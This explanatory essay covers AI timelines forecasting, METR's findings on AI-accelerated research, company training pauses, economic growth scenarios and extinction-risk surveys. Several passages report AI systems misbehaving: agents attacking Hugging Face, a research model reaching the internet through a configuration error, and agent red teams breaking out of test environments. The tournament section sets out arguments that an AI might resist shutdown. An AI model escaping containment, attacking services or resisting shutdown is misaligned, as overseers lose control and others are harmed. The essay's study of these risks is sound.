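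The new method doesn't require specifying how long a task an Automated Coder must complete, but it depends on a quantity that is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff estimated that their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled every two months. At that rate, with Kokotajlo's other two figures unchanged, the milestone arrives after 8.5 months instead of 21. He used a slower rate partly because researchers he respects thought progress was slower than the surveys implied.

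### From a benchmark to deployed ability

The same AI system can have very different horizons on different kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on tasks like METR's. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' own work, horizons are a half to a third as long as on METR's.

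A forecaster can convert these ratios into time. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, which take about 13 months at the fast rate of one every 89 days. A factor of two or three is 1 to 1.6 doublings, which take three to five months at the fast rate and seven to eleven at the slow one. Naam's larger gap, of 33 to 41 times, takes 15 months at the fast rate and about three years at the slow one. These conversions assume that horizons on real work grow as fast as horizons on the benchmark. Redwood Research sees no sign that its smaller gap is growing rapidly, but the gap Naam found at OpenAI has been widening.

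None of these figures includes the time society would take to adapt. In HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, says that enormous inertia in the real world will slow complete social change.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The time-horizon trend already reflects ordinary advances in training methods, but not a shift of research from people to AI. METR's investigation at Anthropic found evidence of such a shift. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. A slower trend fitted to the years before October 2025 would therefore underestimate later progress.

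The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR also cautioned that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

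METR also saw no sign of bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

Readers can't check much of this themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's own analysis.

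### Shortages, wars and pauses

Other events could slow progress. AI ability has improved partly because computing power grew rapidly for years, and a shortage of chips or electricity could slow that growth. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly even without a crisis. If a shortage halved the rate of progress for a year, every later milestone would arrive six months behind the trend. A war that closed the main chip factories or a law against large training runs could delay progress for much longer.

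The pauses of 2026 provide some evidence about voluntary slowdowns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped some work for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, but smaller training runs continued. Other research and product work also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The new monitoring had a more lasting effect, adding about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

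Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. They succeeded by finding previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then fixed.

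OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. Even if they had stopped all progress at the company, the delay would have been only about 28% of one 89-day doubling. A forecaster who counted both as interruptions would find that interruptions are common, but would be badly wrong to assume that each one delays progress by a year.

Longer pauses are possible. OpenAI has said it will slow or stop developing any system it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. METR's data end in October, too soon to show whether the call had any effect.

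### What an unconditional forecast adds

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters announced that their dates would assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They admitted that they had been unclear about this before, and that some of them had already been making the assumption. In November they used a slightly different condition, "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A war that destroyed chip factories, for example, would delay AI without being a deliberate slowdown.

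A conditional date is useful to a government deciding whether to slow AI down, since it needs to know what would happen otherwise. Someone who wants to know when AGI will actually arrive needs three more estimates: how likely an interruption is, how long it would last, and how much of the lost progress companies would make up afterwards.

Suppose the chance of an interruption is 25% in any given year. The chance of at least one in two years is

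1 − 0.75² ≈ 44%

Suppose also that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving within those two years if nothing interrupts progress, and a 25% chance if something does. The unconditional forecast is then

0.56 × 60% + 0.44 × 25% ≈ 45%

If the interruptions were as short as OpenAI's, the 25% might be closer to 58%, and the overall forecast would be about 59%. The length of an interruption can therefore matter more than its probability.

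The example also assumes that an interruption is equally likely whether AI advances quickly or slowly. OpenAI paused because its models had become dangerous, which suggests pauses are more likely when progress is fast. If so, applying the same 25% to every case removes too little probability from the earliest dates.

### Mixing forecasts

A forecaster who doesn't fully trust a trend can combine it with a slower model, such as one based on the history of other technologies, and reserve some weight for possibilities that neither includes. In the invented example below, the trend gets 50% of the weight, the slower model 35% and those other possibilities 15%. Each column gives the chance that AGI has arrived by the end of the year, after allowing for interruptions.

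| By the end of | Trend (50%) | Slower model (35%) | Remainder (15%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 0% | 5% | 11% |
| 2029 | 50% | 3% | 12% | 28% |
| 2032 | 80% | 10% | 22% | 47% |
| 2036 | 92% | 16% | 30% | 56% |
| 2050 | 99% | 45% | 50% | 73% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 70% | 89% |

The median of the combined forecast is 2034, compared with the end of 2029 for the trend and about 2057 for the slower model. The forecaster finds it by averaging the probabilities for each year and then taking the year in which the running total passes 50%. Averaging the three medians directly, with the same weights, would give 2042, which is wrong because it gives the latest dates too much influence.

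The trend alone gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and a 1% chance that AGI has not arrived by 2050. Adding the other models makes the forecast later, changing those chances to 11% and 27%. The combined forecast is still earlier than that of the slower model alone, which gives a zero chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and a 55% chance of no AGI by 2050.

The median is also sensitive to the trend's weight. If that weight rises to 60%, and the other two shrink in proportion, the median moves to mid-2032. If it falls to 40%, the median moves to late 2037. The chance of AGI by the end of 2027 changes only a little, from 13% with the higher weight to 9% with the lower. The median moves so much because it falls in the 2030s, after most of the trend's probability and before most of the slower model's. Two people who disagree slightly about the weights can report dates five years apart, so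 publishing probabilities for several years is better than publishing a single date.

### The latest dates from AI Futures

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to HotNews.ro. By April, its forecasters had moved the date for autonomous coding to about 2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, would probably arrive in 2027. A company reaches that milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

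METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress happen about 1.7 times as fast as it would have without AI, and they put this speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The calculation fits METR's figures, because 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7. Earlier in the year, Second Thoughts had pointed out that AI Futures' estimate of the speed-up from AI was 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The two measures are not identical, but such a large change within a year suggests that neither is very reliable.

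Lifland and colleagues then forecast the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. Extending recent progress in a straight line gives a date by the end of 2027, and extrapolating staff estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their main model can also simulate thousands of possible futures. In those where AI's contribution in November 2026 matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027.

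That last result needs caution because, three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of the model. Keeping only the matching simulations shows what the model implies if it is sound and something unlikely happened. But such an unlikely result is also a reason to suspect that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues discuss what might have gone wrong but reach no firm conclusions. When they also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates became later.

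The methods are also not independent. Most depend on METR's estimate, on Anthropic employees' reports of their own productivity, or on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI performs. If work at Anthropic is unusual, or if its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the forecasts will be too early for the same reason.

Other forecasters also changed direction. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracked researchers who had published repeated forecasts. During 2025, only one moved to an earlier date. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. FutureSearch adds that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expect to move earlier, they should do so now. Dates that move by years in both directions within months need wide ranges around them,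 although the reversals don't show that any single revision was a mistake.

### Comparing them with a panel of experts

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI. To count, a commercially available system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. It could cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaced. Panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. They then gave a date, assuming that this would happen.

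| Forecast | Milestone | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Panel's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, as the panel defines it | Most panelists agree before 2100 that it exists | Median 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |
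| Panel's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | The same | Median 2047 |

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the condition would be met. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Interpolating between the last two gives a 50% chance by about 2057, rather than by 2050. These figures are approximate because the median probability and the median date may come from different people.

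Definitions explain little of the gap. AI Futures' second milestone requires more ability than the panel's AGI because it compares AI with top experts, not professionals at the 90th percentile. But the panel adds requirements on cost, commercial release and general agreement, which could take several years to meet. AI Futures' condition also explains part of the gap, but not most of it. Suppose we take 50%, the middle of AI Futures' range, and assume a 44% chance of a slowdown that would rule out AGI before 2028. That still leaves a 28% chance of AGI before 2028, more than the panel gives for the whole period to 2039.

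The panel answered six months before METR's report, and its members may have changed their minds since, but they already expected the trend to slow. The median expert predicted that AI would not reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours until 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026, the time horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027 even at the slow doubling time of 207 days. The record of short-range AI forecasts in the previous section suggests that the experts' date is too late for this benchmark. That record is much weaker evidence that they are wrong about AGI, because factors besides software ability could delay AGI.

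When the same survey asked directly about AI's effect on society, the experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. That threshold is close to the definition of transformative AI, and the 35% figure is higher than the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may come from comparing averages with medians, and part from the panel's strict definition of AGI.

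### How much evidence should an early date need?

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky estimated a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He focuses on AI that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Many people respond to forecasts like these by saying that such an extraordinary event requires extraordinary evidence. Karnofsky argues that this objection depends on an unstated starting probability, so the useful question is what that probability should be.

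One reason for scepticism is that any given century is unlikely to be the most important in history. Karnofsky gives this century a 15–30% chance, but humanity may have had thousands of centuries and may have many more to come. He replies that this century is unusual even before we consider AI, because the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history. He also thinks people may well start a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100,000 years, which would give each of those 1,000 centuries about a one in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one.

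By Bayes' theorem, raising the probability that this century is the most important in history from one in 1,000 to 15% requires evidence about 180 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Raising it to 30% requires evidence about 430 times as likely. Going from Davidson's 20% chance of AGI by 2100 to Karnofsky's two-thirds requires evidence only eight times as likely, and going from Davidson's 8% by 2036 to 10% requires evidence 1.3 times as likely. These are different claims, since AI could transform society in a century that wasn't the most important, but forecasting a date for transformative AI requires much weaker evidence than calling this century the most important in history.

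Karnofsky takes another objection more seriously, at least for early dates. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and AI had not visibly changed that when he wrote. He says this makes him especially sceptical of forecasts that transformative AI will arrive by 2036. For later dates, he answers that growth has mostly accelerated over economic history as a whole. One projection of that longer pattern leads to explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, although he doesn't use it as his main forecast. The choice between two centuries of steady growth and several millennia of acceleration is another choice of reference class, and Karnofsky has shown only that the longer period is also a reasonable one.

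He also rejects the claim that AI experts have always predicted human-level AI would arrive soon. In the histories he cites, the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and afterwards few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Past failures are therefore a weaker reason to dismiss today's forecasts than people often assume. All these arguments lower the amount of evidence a forecast needs, but none of them provides evidence for a particular year.

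Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, argued in 2026 for "broad timelines". He thinks the evidence is too weak to settle on a date, so people should spread their probability over a wide range of years instead of choosing between "short" and "long" timelines, and should prepare for both early and late arrival. The gap between AI Futures and the panel supports his view, since it shows that informed people who know the same public trends disagree by decades. The shifts in AI Futures' own dates also support it.

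A wide range can also hide a failure to weigh the evidence. Someone who spreads probability evenly over the years from 2027 to 2100 gives AGI a 4% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. The mixed forecast above also extends to 2100, but gives 28%. These figures would justify very different preparations for the next three years, and the breadth of the forecasts doesn't explain why one figure is better than the other.

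One way to tell the difference is to ask how new evidence would change the forecast. Suppose the forecaster with the mixed model thinks there was a 20% chance of seeing findings like METR's if the trend model is right, 2% if the slower model is right and 5% if neither is. Updating on those findings changes the weights to 87%, 6% and 7%. The median moves from 2034 to 2030, and the chance of no AGI by 2050 falls from 27% to about 8%. The forecast is still broad, but the evidence has changed it, and other people can dispute the three likelihoods. A forecaster who distrusts findings that depend on redacted data would set those likelihoods closer together, so the weights would change less.

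## Forecasting the effects of transformative AI

A forecaster who knew when AGI would arrive would still have to work out how it would change the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two questions in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

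Respondents forecast American growth, employment and inequality up to 2050. They then forecast them again on the assumption that AI had reached one of three levels by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
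- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely firms use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows each group's median forecasts, with the two kinds of AI expert combined. Participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was about 62% in early 2026.

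| Group | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | The same, if progress is rapid | Participation in 2050 | The same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists also expected growth of 2.5% for 2025 to 2029, higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. But even the growth they forecast if AI progresses rapidly is below the United States' average of about 4% between 1951 and 1973.

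The fall in participation would affect more people. Participation drops by seven points in the rapid scenario and by 2.8 in the slow one, where an ageing population causes most of the drop. Among 270 million adults, the 4.2-point difference is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs.

Many economists justified their forecasts with base rates. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and they expected AI to spread just as unevenly. They also mentioned trade wars, falling immigration and shortages of electricity and chips. These are good reasons to expect a delay, but Karger and colleagues suspect that some respondents kept their forecasts too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently beside the questions. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey.

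### Do people disagree about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasts of AI's economic effects differ mainly because people disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the economists' forecasts by source. For growth in 2030, about 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about growth within the same AI scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely each scenario was. For participation in 2050, disagreement within the same scenario accounted for 40% of the variance, and disagreement about how likely each scenario was accounted for 0.2%. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mostly about what capable AI would do to the economy.

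That conclusion depends on how small an effect the economists expected. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Suppose one economist gives it 7% and another gives it 20%, and both think it would add one percentage point to growth. Their overall forecasts then differ by 0.13 points. If both thought it would add 18 points, the same disagreement about AI would make their forecasts differ by 2.3 points. Cunningham's explanation could therefore still be right about the wider debate, which includes people who expect enormous effects.

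Two respondents might also have read "rapid" differently, one imagining AI that just meets the description and the other AI far beyond it. Karger and colleagues would then have counted a disagreement about AI as one about economics. They think this rarely happened, because respondents' written explanations described similar systems. Another group of experts, surveyed in February 2026, thought rapid progress more likely but gave much the same economic forecasts, which also supports their conclusion.

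The institute's own expert panel had answered a question with similar scenarios in 2025. One critic objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that can load a dishwasher, so no option described the view of people who expected less. A co-author of the panel's report replied that respondents were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. That is a fair answer to the complaint about a missing option, but calling such large advances "slow" may still have changed what respondents considered normal. The objection applies equally to Karger and colleagues' scenarios.

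The critic's other objection led to a correction. Panel members had estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, and the institute reported their average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a probability. Someone certain that AI will end up on the border between moderate and rapid progress might expect half the panel to choose "rapid", and would then answer 50% without believing that rapid progress had a 50% chance. The institute's report now describes the 23% as an expected share of the panel's votes. Karger and colleagues asked for probabilities, so the correction doesn't affect their 14%.

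### Which past is the right guide?

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. The information technology boom of the late 1990s added perhaps 0.65 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and capital don't explain. The economists' forecasts imply that AI will add about half as much by 2030 and about the same by 2050. Those figures are sensible if AI's effects are like those of earlier general-purpose technologies.

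Growth has not always been so steady, however. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2000 that the world economy has passed through several growth modes, each with a roughly constant rate. In round numbers, output doubled every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth was about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 67 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another mode brought a similar increase, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson also estimated that output grew by a factor of a few hundred within each mode, which is eight or nine doublings. If the industrial mode follows the same pattern, it could end within this century.

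Hanson's model is based on only two transitions. It also depends on figures for prehistoric output, which nobody recorded. Economists estimate that output by multiplying a guess at the population by a guess at what each person needed to survive.

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, published a different model in 2020. Instead of separate modes, it has one continuous acceleration, in which the growth rate, *g*, depends on the size of the economy, *Y*:

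*g* = *sY*^*B*

Here *s* and *B* are constants, and the full model adds random shocks. If *B* were zero, growth would be steady. Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE and found that *B* was about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. Output growing this way becomes infinite after 1/(*Bg*) years. Since infinite output is impossible, the pattern would have to break by that date, for which Roodman's median estimate was 2047.

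But the world economy now grows by about 3% a year, and putting that rate into the formula gives a wait of 61 years, until the late 2080s. The long-run curve that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of almost 7% in 2020, about twice as fast as the economy has been growing.

The early data are a problem for Roodman too. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in 2020 that population estimates for the centuries before 1500 are too unreliable to show whether growth was already accelerating. If it wasn't, growth may have accelerated only once, during the industrial revolution, in which case a smooth curve would be the wrong model.

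The usual explanation for the long acceleration in growth is a feedback loop. More people had more ideas, better ideas raised output, and higher output fed more people. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, which would explain why growth has been steady since. Whether growth accelerates again depends on whether AI can do the work that a larger population would have done, because a company can turn output into more AI systems much faster than a society can raise more workers. The same theory therefore fits both the acceleration and the steady growth that followed, and a forecaster has to estimate how much human work AI will replace.

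### The case for and against explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for explosive growth, meaning economic growth far faster than in recent history. As Karger and colleagues summarise their work, they put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if somebody develops AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. As a simplified example of why growth could be so fast, suppose an AI system earns back its cost, including chips and electricity, in a year, and its owners spend 30% of the earnings on more systems. The number of systems then grows by 30% a year, as long as additional systems remain equally useful. If some of them also discover better methods, growth speeds up.

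Daron Acemoglu estimated a far smaller effect by counting tasks. He began with research suggesting that AI could help with about 20% of the work in the American economy, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of that within ten years. That leaves about 4.6% of all tasks. With average cost savings of around 15%, the total gain is

4.6% × 15% ≈ 0.7%

over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The multiplication is sound if the effects are small, but the inputs describe AI that resembles the systems of 2024. They leave out AI that does research, invents products or takes over most jobs. Acemoglu's figure is therefore a forecast for slow progress, and tells us little about what would follow from transformative AI.

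Work from 2025 mostly concerns the same modest kind of AI. Alexander Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model projected that AI would make American output 1.5% larger by 2035 and 3.7% larger by 2075. OECD researchers estimated that it could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. By contrast, Anton Korinek modelled an economy after AGI in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

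The best argument against explosive growth is that the tasks AI can't do would limit total output. Suppose the economy needs every kind of task in fixed proportions, and AI does some of them instantly and for free. Workers can then move to the remaining tasks, but output can grow only until all the workers are doing those tasks. The table shows this limit and the extra growth it allows if the change takes 20 years.

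| Share of present work that AI does for free | Output per worker rises at most | Extra growth per year over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5% |
| 90% | 10 times | 12% |
| 99% | 100 times | 26% |

Automating half of all work would add something like the postwar boom to ordinary growth, but explosive growth requires AI to automate nearly all work. Assuming fixed proportions is pessimistic, because people would buy more of whatever became cheap. On the other hand, the table omits the power stations, factories and permits that real AI systems need.

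AI's abilities in the rapid scenario are close to those in the bottom row, yet the economists expected growth of only 3.5% fifteen to twenty years later. They also expected generative AI to assist with 62% of working hours by 2050 in that scenario, so they thought firms would use it. Slow adoption explains a low forecast for 2030 better than one for 2050. Their forecast makes more sense if they doubted that people would allow or trust AI to do nearly everything, even if it were able to.

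Employment data are so far compatible with both continuity and the beginning of a much larger change. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others, and their August 2026 update put the gap at 19%. Researchers using Danish data found a similar decline, but it was unrelated to whether a worker's own employer had adopted AI.

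### When a median hides the extremes

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to growth of 2% a year and a 10% chance to 20%. The median is 2%, exactly as it would be if explosive growth were impossible. The mean is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

The mean growth rate of 3.8% shows that something unusual is possible, but it isn't one of the outcomes the forecaster expects. It also gives a poor idea of the future size of the economy. An economy growing at 3.8% would be 2.5 times as large after 25 years. The forecast gives the economy a 90% chance of being 1.6 times as large and a 10% chance of being 95 times as large, so its expected size is 11 times today's. Publishing both outcomes with their probabilities avoids both problems.

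A survey's headline forecast can hide even more when it is the median of the respondents' own medians, as it is in Karger and colleagues' study. Suppose everyone in a group gave explosive growth a 40% chance. Each person's median would still be 2%, and so would the group's, although the mean would be 9.2%. The study's headline forecast of 2.5% therefore doesn't show that the economists considered explosive growth unlikely.

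Other results from the survey are better evidence on that point. The median economist gave only a 10% chance that yearly growth would exceed 7% in the late 2040s, even with rapid AI progress. Karger and colleagues also averaged respondents' full probability distributions instead of taking medians. The median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress is 55%, but the averaged forecast includes about a 14% chance that participation falls below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce. They capped growth outcomes at 10% to stop a few forecasts from dominating the spread. Some AI experts had predicted growth well above the cap, so this calculation can't show how far the extremes extended.

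### Catastrophes in the historical record

Growth statistics leave out the possibility that AI kills a large part of humanity. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt collected base rates for disasters on that scale. He searched Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour for events that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. He found 17, including 11 since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. All of them were wars, famines or epidemics.

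Deadlier events were rarer in a regular way. Above the 1% threshold, an event ten times as deadly was about ten times less frequent, which gives a rate of 0.2% a year for events that kill 10% of humanity. If that rate continued, the chance of at least one between 2022 and 2100 would be

1 − 0.998^78 ≈ 14%

The recorded rate jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, probably because older disasters are missing from the lists. No event has killed 1% of humanity within a decade since China's great famine ended in 1961. That is only weak evidence that the danger has fallen, because a 65-year gap would occur by chance 27% of the time even if the risk were still 2% a year. Steinhardt thinks better food production has brought a lasting drop in famines, but he is less sure that the decline in major wars will continue.

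None of the events behind these rates involved AI, which is an obvious objection to using them for AI. Steinhardt replies that the record shows which properties make something dangerous. Many technologies have appeared since 1500 and none directly caused a catastrophe of this size, so being new isn't enough to make something that dangerous. The worst disasters came from things that were large from the start, such as changes in climate, or that could spread by copying themselves or coordinating, as diseases and armies do. AI systems can copy themselves, adapt quickly to new data and be trained to work together. These properties are a reason to take AI more seriously than most inventions, but they don't provide a rate for catastrophes caused by AI.

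He also considered the extinction of other species, where the choice of cases matters even more. A typical species has about a one in a million chance of dying out each year. Between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, about 34% of mammal species disappeared, compared with the 4% expected at the usual rate. Human hunting was probably the main cause on the large continents outside Africa and Eurasia. Most predators don't exterminate their prey, because the prey evolve defences and the predators starve when prey becomes scarce. Humans hunted animals that had not evolved defences against them, and could eat something else when one species ran out. An AI system that didn't depend on people, and that improved faster than they could respond, would be in a similar position. The mammal extinctions provide no evidence about whether anyone will build such a system, which is the point in dispute.

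### Forecasts of extinction from AI

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also asked about disasters up to 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance that more than 10% of humanity would die within a five-year period from any cause, and a 1% chance of extinction. The median expert gave 20% and 6%. Steinhardt's rate of 14% falls between the two catastrophe forecasts, but it counts deaths over a decade instead of five years, so it should be somewhat higher than a forecast based on the same record. The superforecasters were thus roughly in line with history, while the experts expected this century to be more dangerous than the last five.

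The two groups disagreed most about AI. A summary by Hadshar and the institute gives the median forecasts for extinction caused by AI. In the tournament, extinction meant a fall in the human population below 5,000. The lower rows cover the fifth of each group that best predicted other participants' answers.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
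| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters who best predicted others | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| AI experts who best predicted others | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

The organisers rewarded people for predicting others' answers because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay forecasters for accuracy. There is some evidence that people who do this well also make more accurate short-term forecasts, but none yet for long-term ones. The superforecasters had an advantage at this because many already knew each other's views. The last row comes from only five people.

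In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk again, assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. The median superforecaster's estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median AI expert's rose from 2% to 6%. The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' fell only from about nine to six, so most of the disagreement was about what AGI would do rather than whether it would arrive. These are rough comparisons of medians, but they are consistent with Karger and colleagues' result for economists.

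Participants who gave low figures argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult because millions of people live in remote places, an AI system would gain little from finding them all, and the rest of humanity would fight back. Some added that governments would regulate AI and keep it away from critical systems, or that AI would strengthen defences as well as attacks. The argument about remote places is a good one against extinction but a weaker one against lesser disasters, and the estimates reflect this. Superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance, and AI experts a 12% chance, of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100, several times their figures for extinction.

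Participants on the other side argued that an AI system might resist being shut down because it could not then achieve its goal. It might also use up resources people need, without any ill will. They expected companies and governments to hand AI control of critical systems because it would be more efficient, and they listed several possible weapons, including engineered diseases. Some thought that people would have to stop every attempt by a hostile system, because a single success would be enough. This argument depends on people not improving their defences after failed attempts. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its estimates do not reflect what companies have since done with such systems.

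Months of discussion and payments for persuasive arguments changed few minds. This may be partly because of who took part, since about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a prominent concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety research were the least worried. That could mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or that worried people seek the arguments out, and a single survey isn't enough to tell which.

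The wording of a question can also change the answers enormously. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. One of the institute's employees thought that tournament participants were less susceptible, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even an effect a thousandth as large would change their estimates by a factor of 750, far more than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

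More recent figures need careful comparison for similar reasons. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the mean Metaculus forecast for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with about three percentage points from AI. The AI share is close to the AI experts' 3%, but the Metaculus figure is a mean, which a few very high estimates can raise, while the tournament's figures are medians. The paper also compares the Metaculus forecast with Toby Ord's estimate of one in six, which includes ten percentage points from AI. Ord's estimate covers the next hundred years and includes any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, so it should be higher than an estimate of extinction alone.

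## Scoring and using forecasts of very unlikely events

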